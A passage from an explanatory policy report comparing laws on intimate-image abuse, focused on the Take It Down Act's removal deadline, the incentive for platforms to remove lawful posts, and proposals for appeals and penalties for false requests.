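| EU ban | Providers, and deployers other than private users | Binds the provider, not the private user | Adopted in June 2026; start date 2 December 2026 |
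| Minnesota ban | Operators and developers | None on the person who runs it | On hold since 2 October 2026 |
| Take It Down Act | People who publish images; platforms | None until someone publishes an image | In force; platform duty since May 2026 |

#### Mistaken removals

Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned before the Act passed that platforms would remove lawful material. A platform that keeps an unlawful image can owe $53,088, while the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith. Refusing a request that a moderator thinks has only a 1% chance of being valid would carry an expected penalty of about $531 if the FTC always acted, much more than most platforms earn from one post. The expected penalty would still be $53 if the FTC pursued one case in ten, so a platform that considers only the money will remove nearly everything.

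People could exploit this to remove adult performers' legal work, evidence of abuse, or news pictures that embarrass them. American copyright law offers some protection against such misuse by letting uploaders contest removals and allowing damages for knowingly false notices, but the Take It Down Act has neither rule.

The Act's supporters answer that a request has to identify the image, carry a signature and state in good faith that the person did not consent. Most false requests should also be easy to spot, because the Act covers only intimate images, and a moderator can see at once that a photograph of a politician making a speech is not one. A slower procedure would defeat the purpose for real victims, because they cannot recall copies that spread while moderators are checking. If a platform removes a post by mistake, it can restore it.

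These replies justify the 48-hour deadline better than they justify the lack of any appeal. Congress could keep the deadline, let the person who posted the image contest the removal afterwards, and penalize false requests. An appeal might require anonymous posters to identify themselves. The penalty would have to apply only to deliberate lies, because a victim might otherwise fear that a failed request would expose her to a lawsuit. The Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or how many posts they restore, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how common mistakes are.
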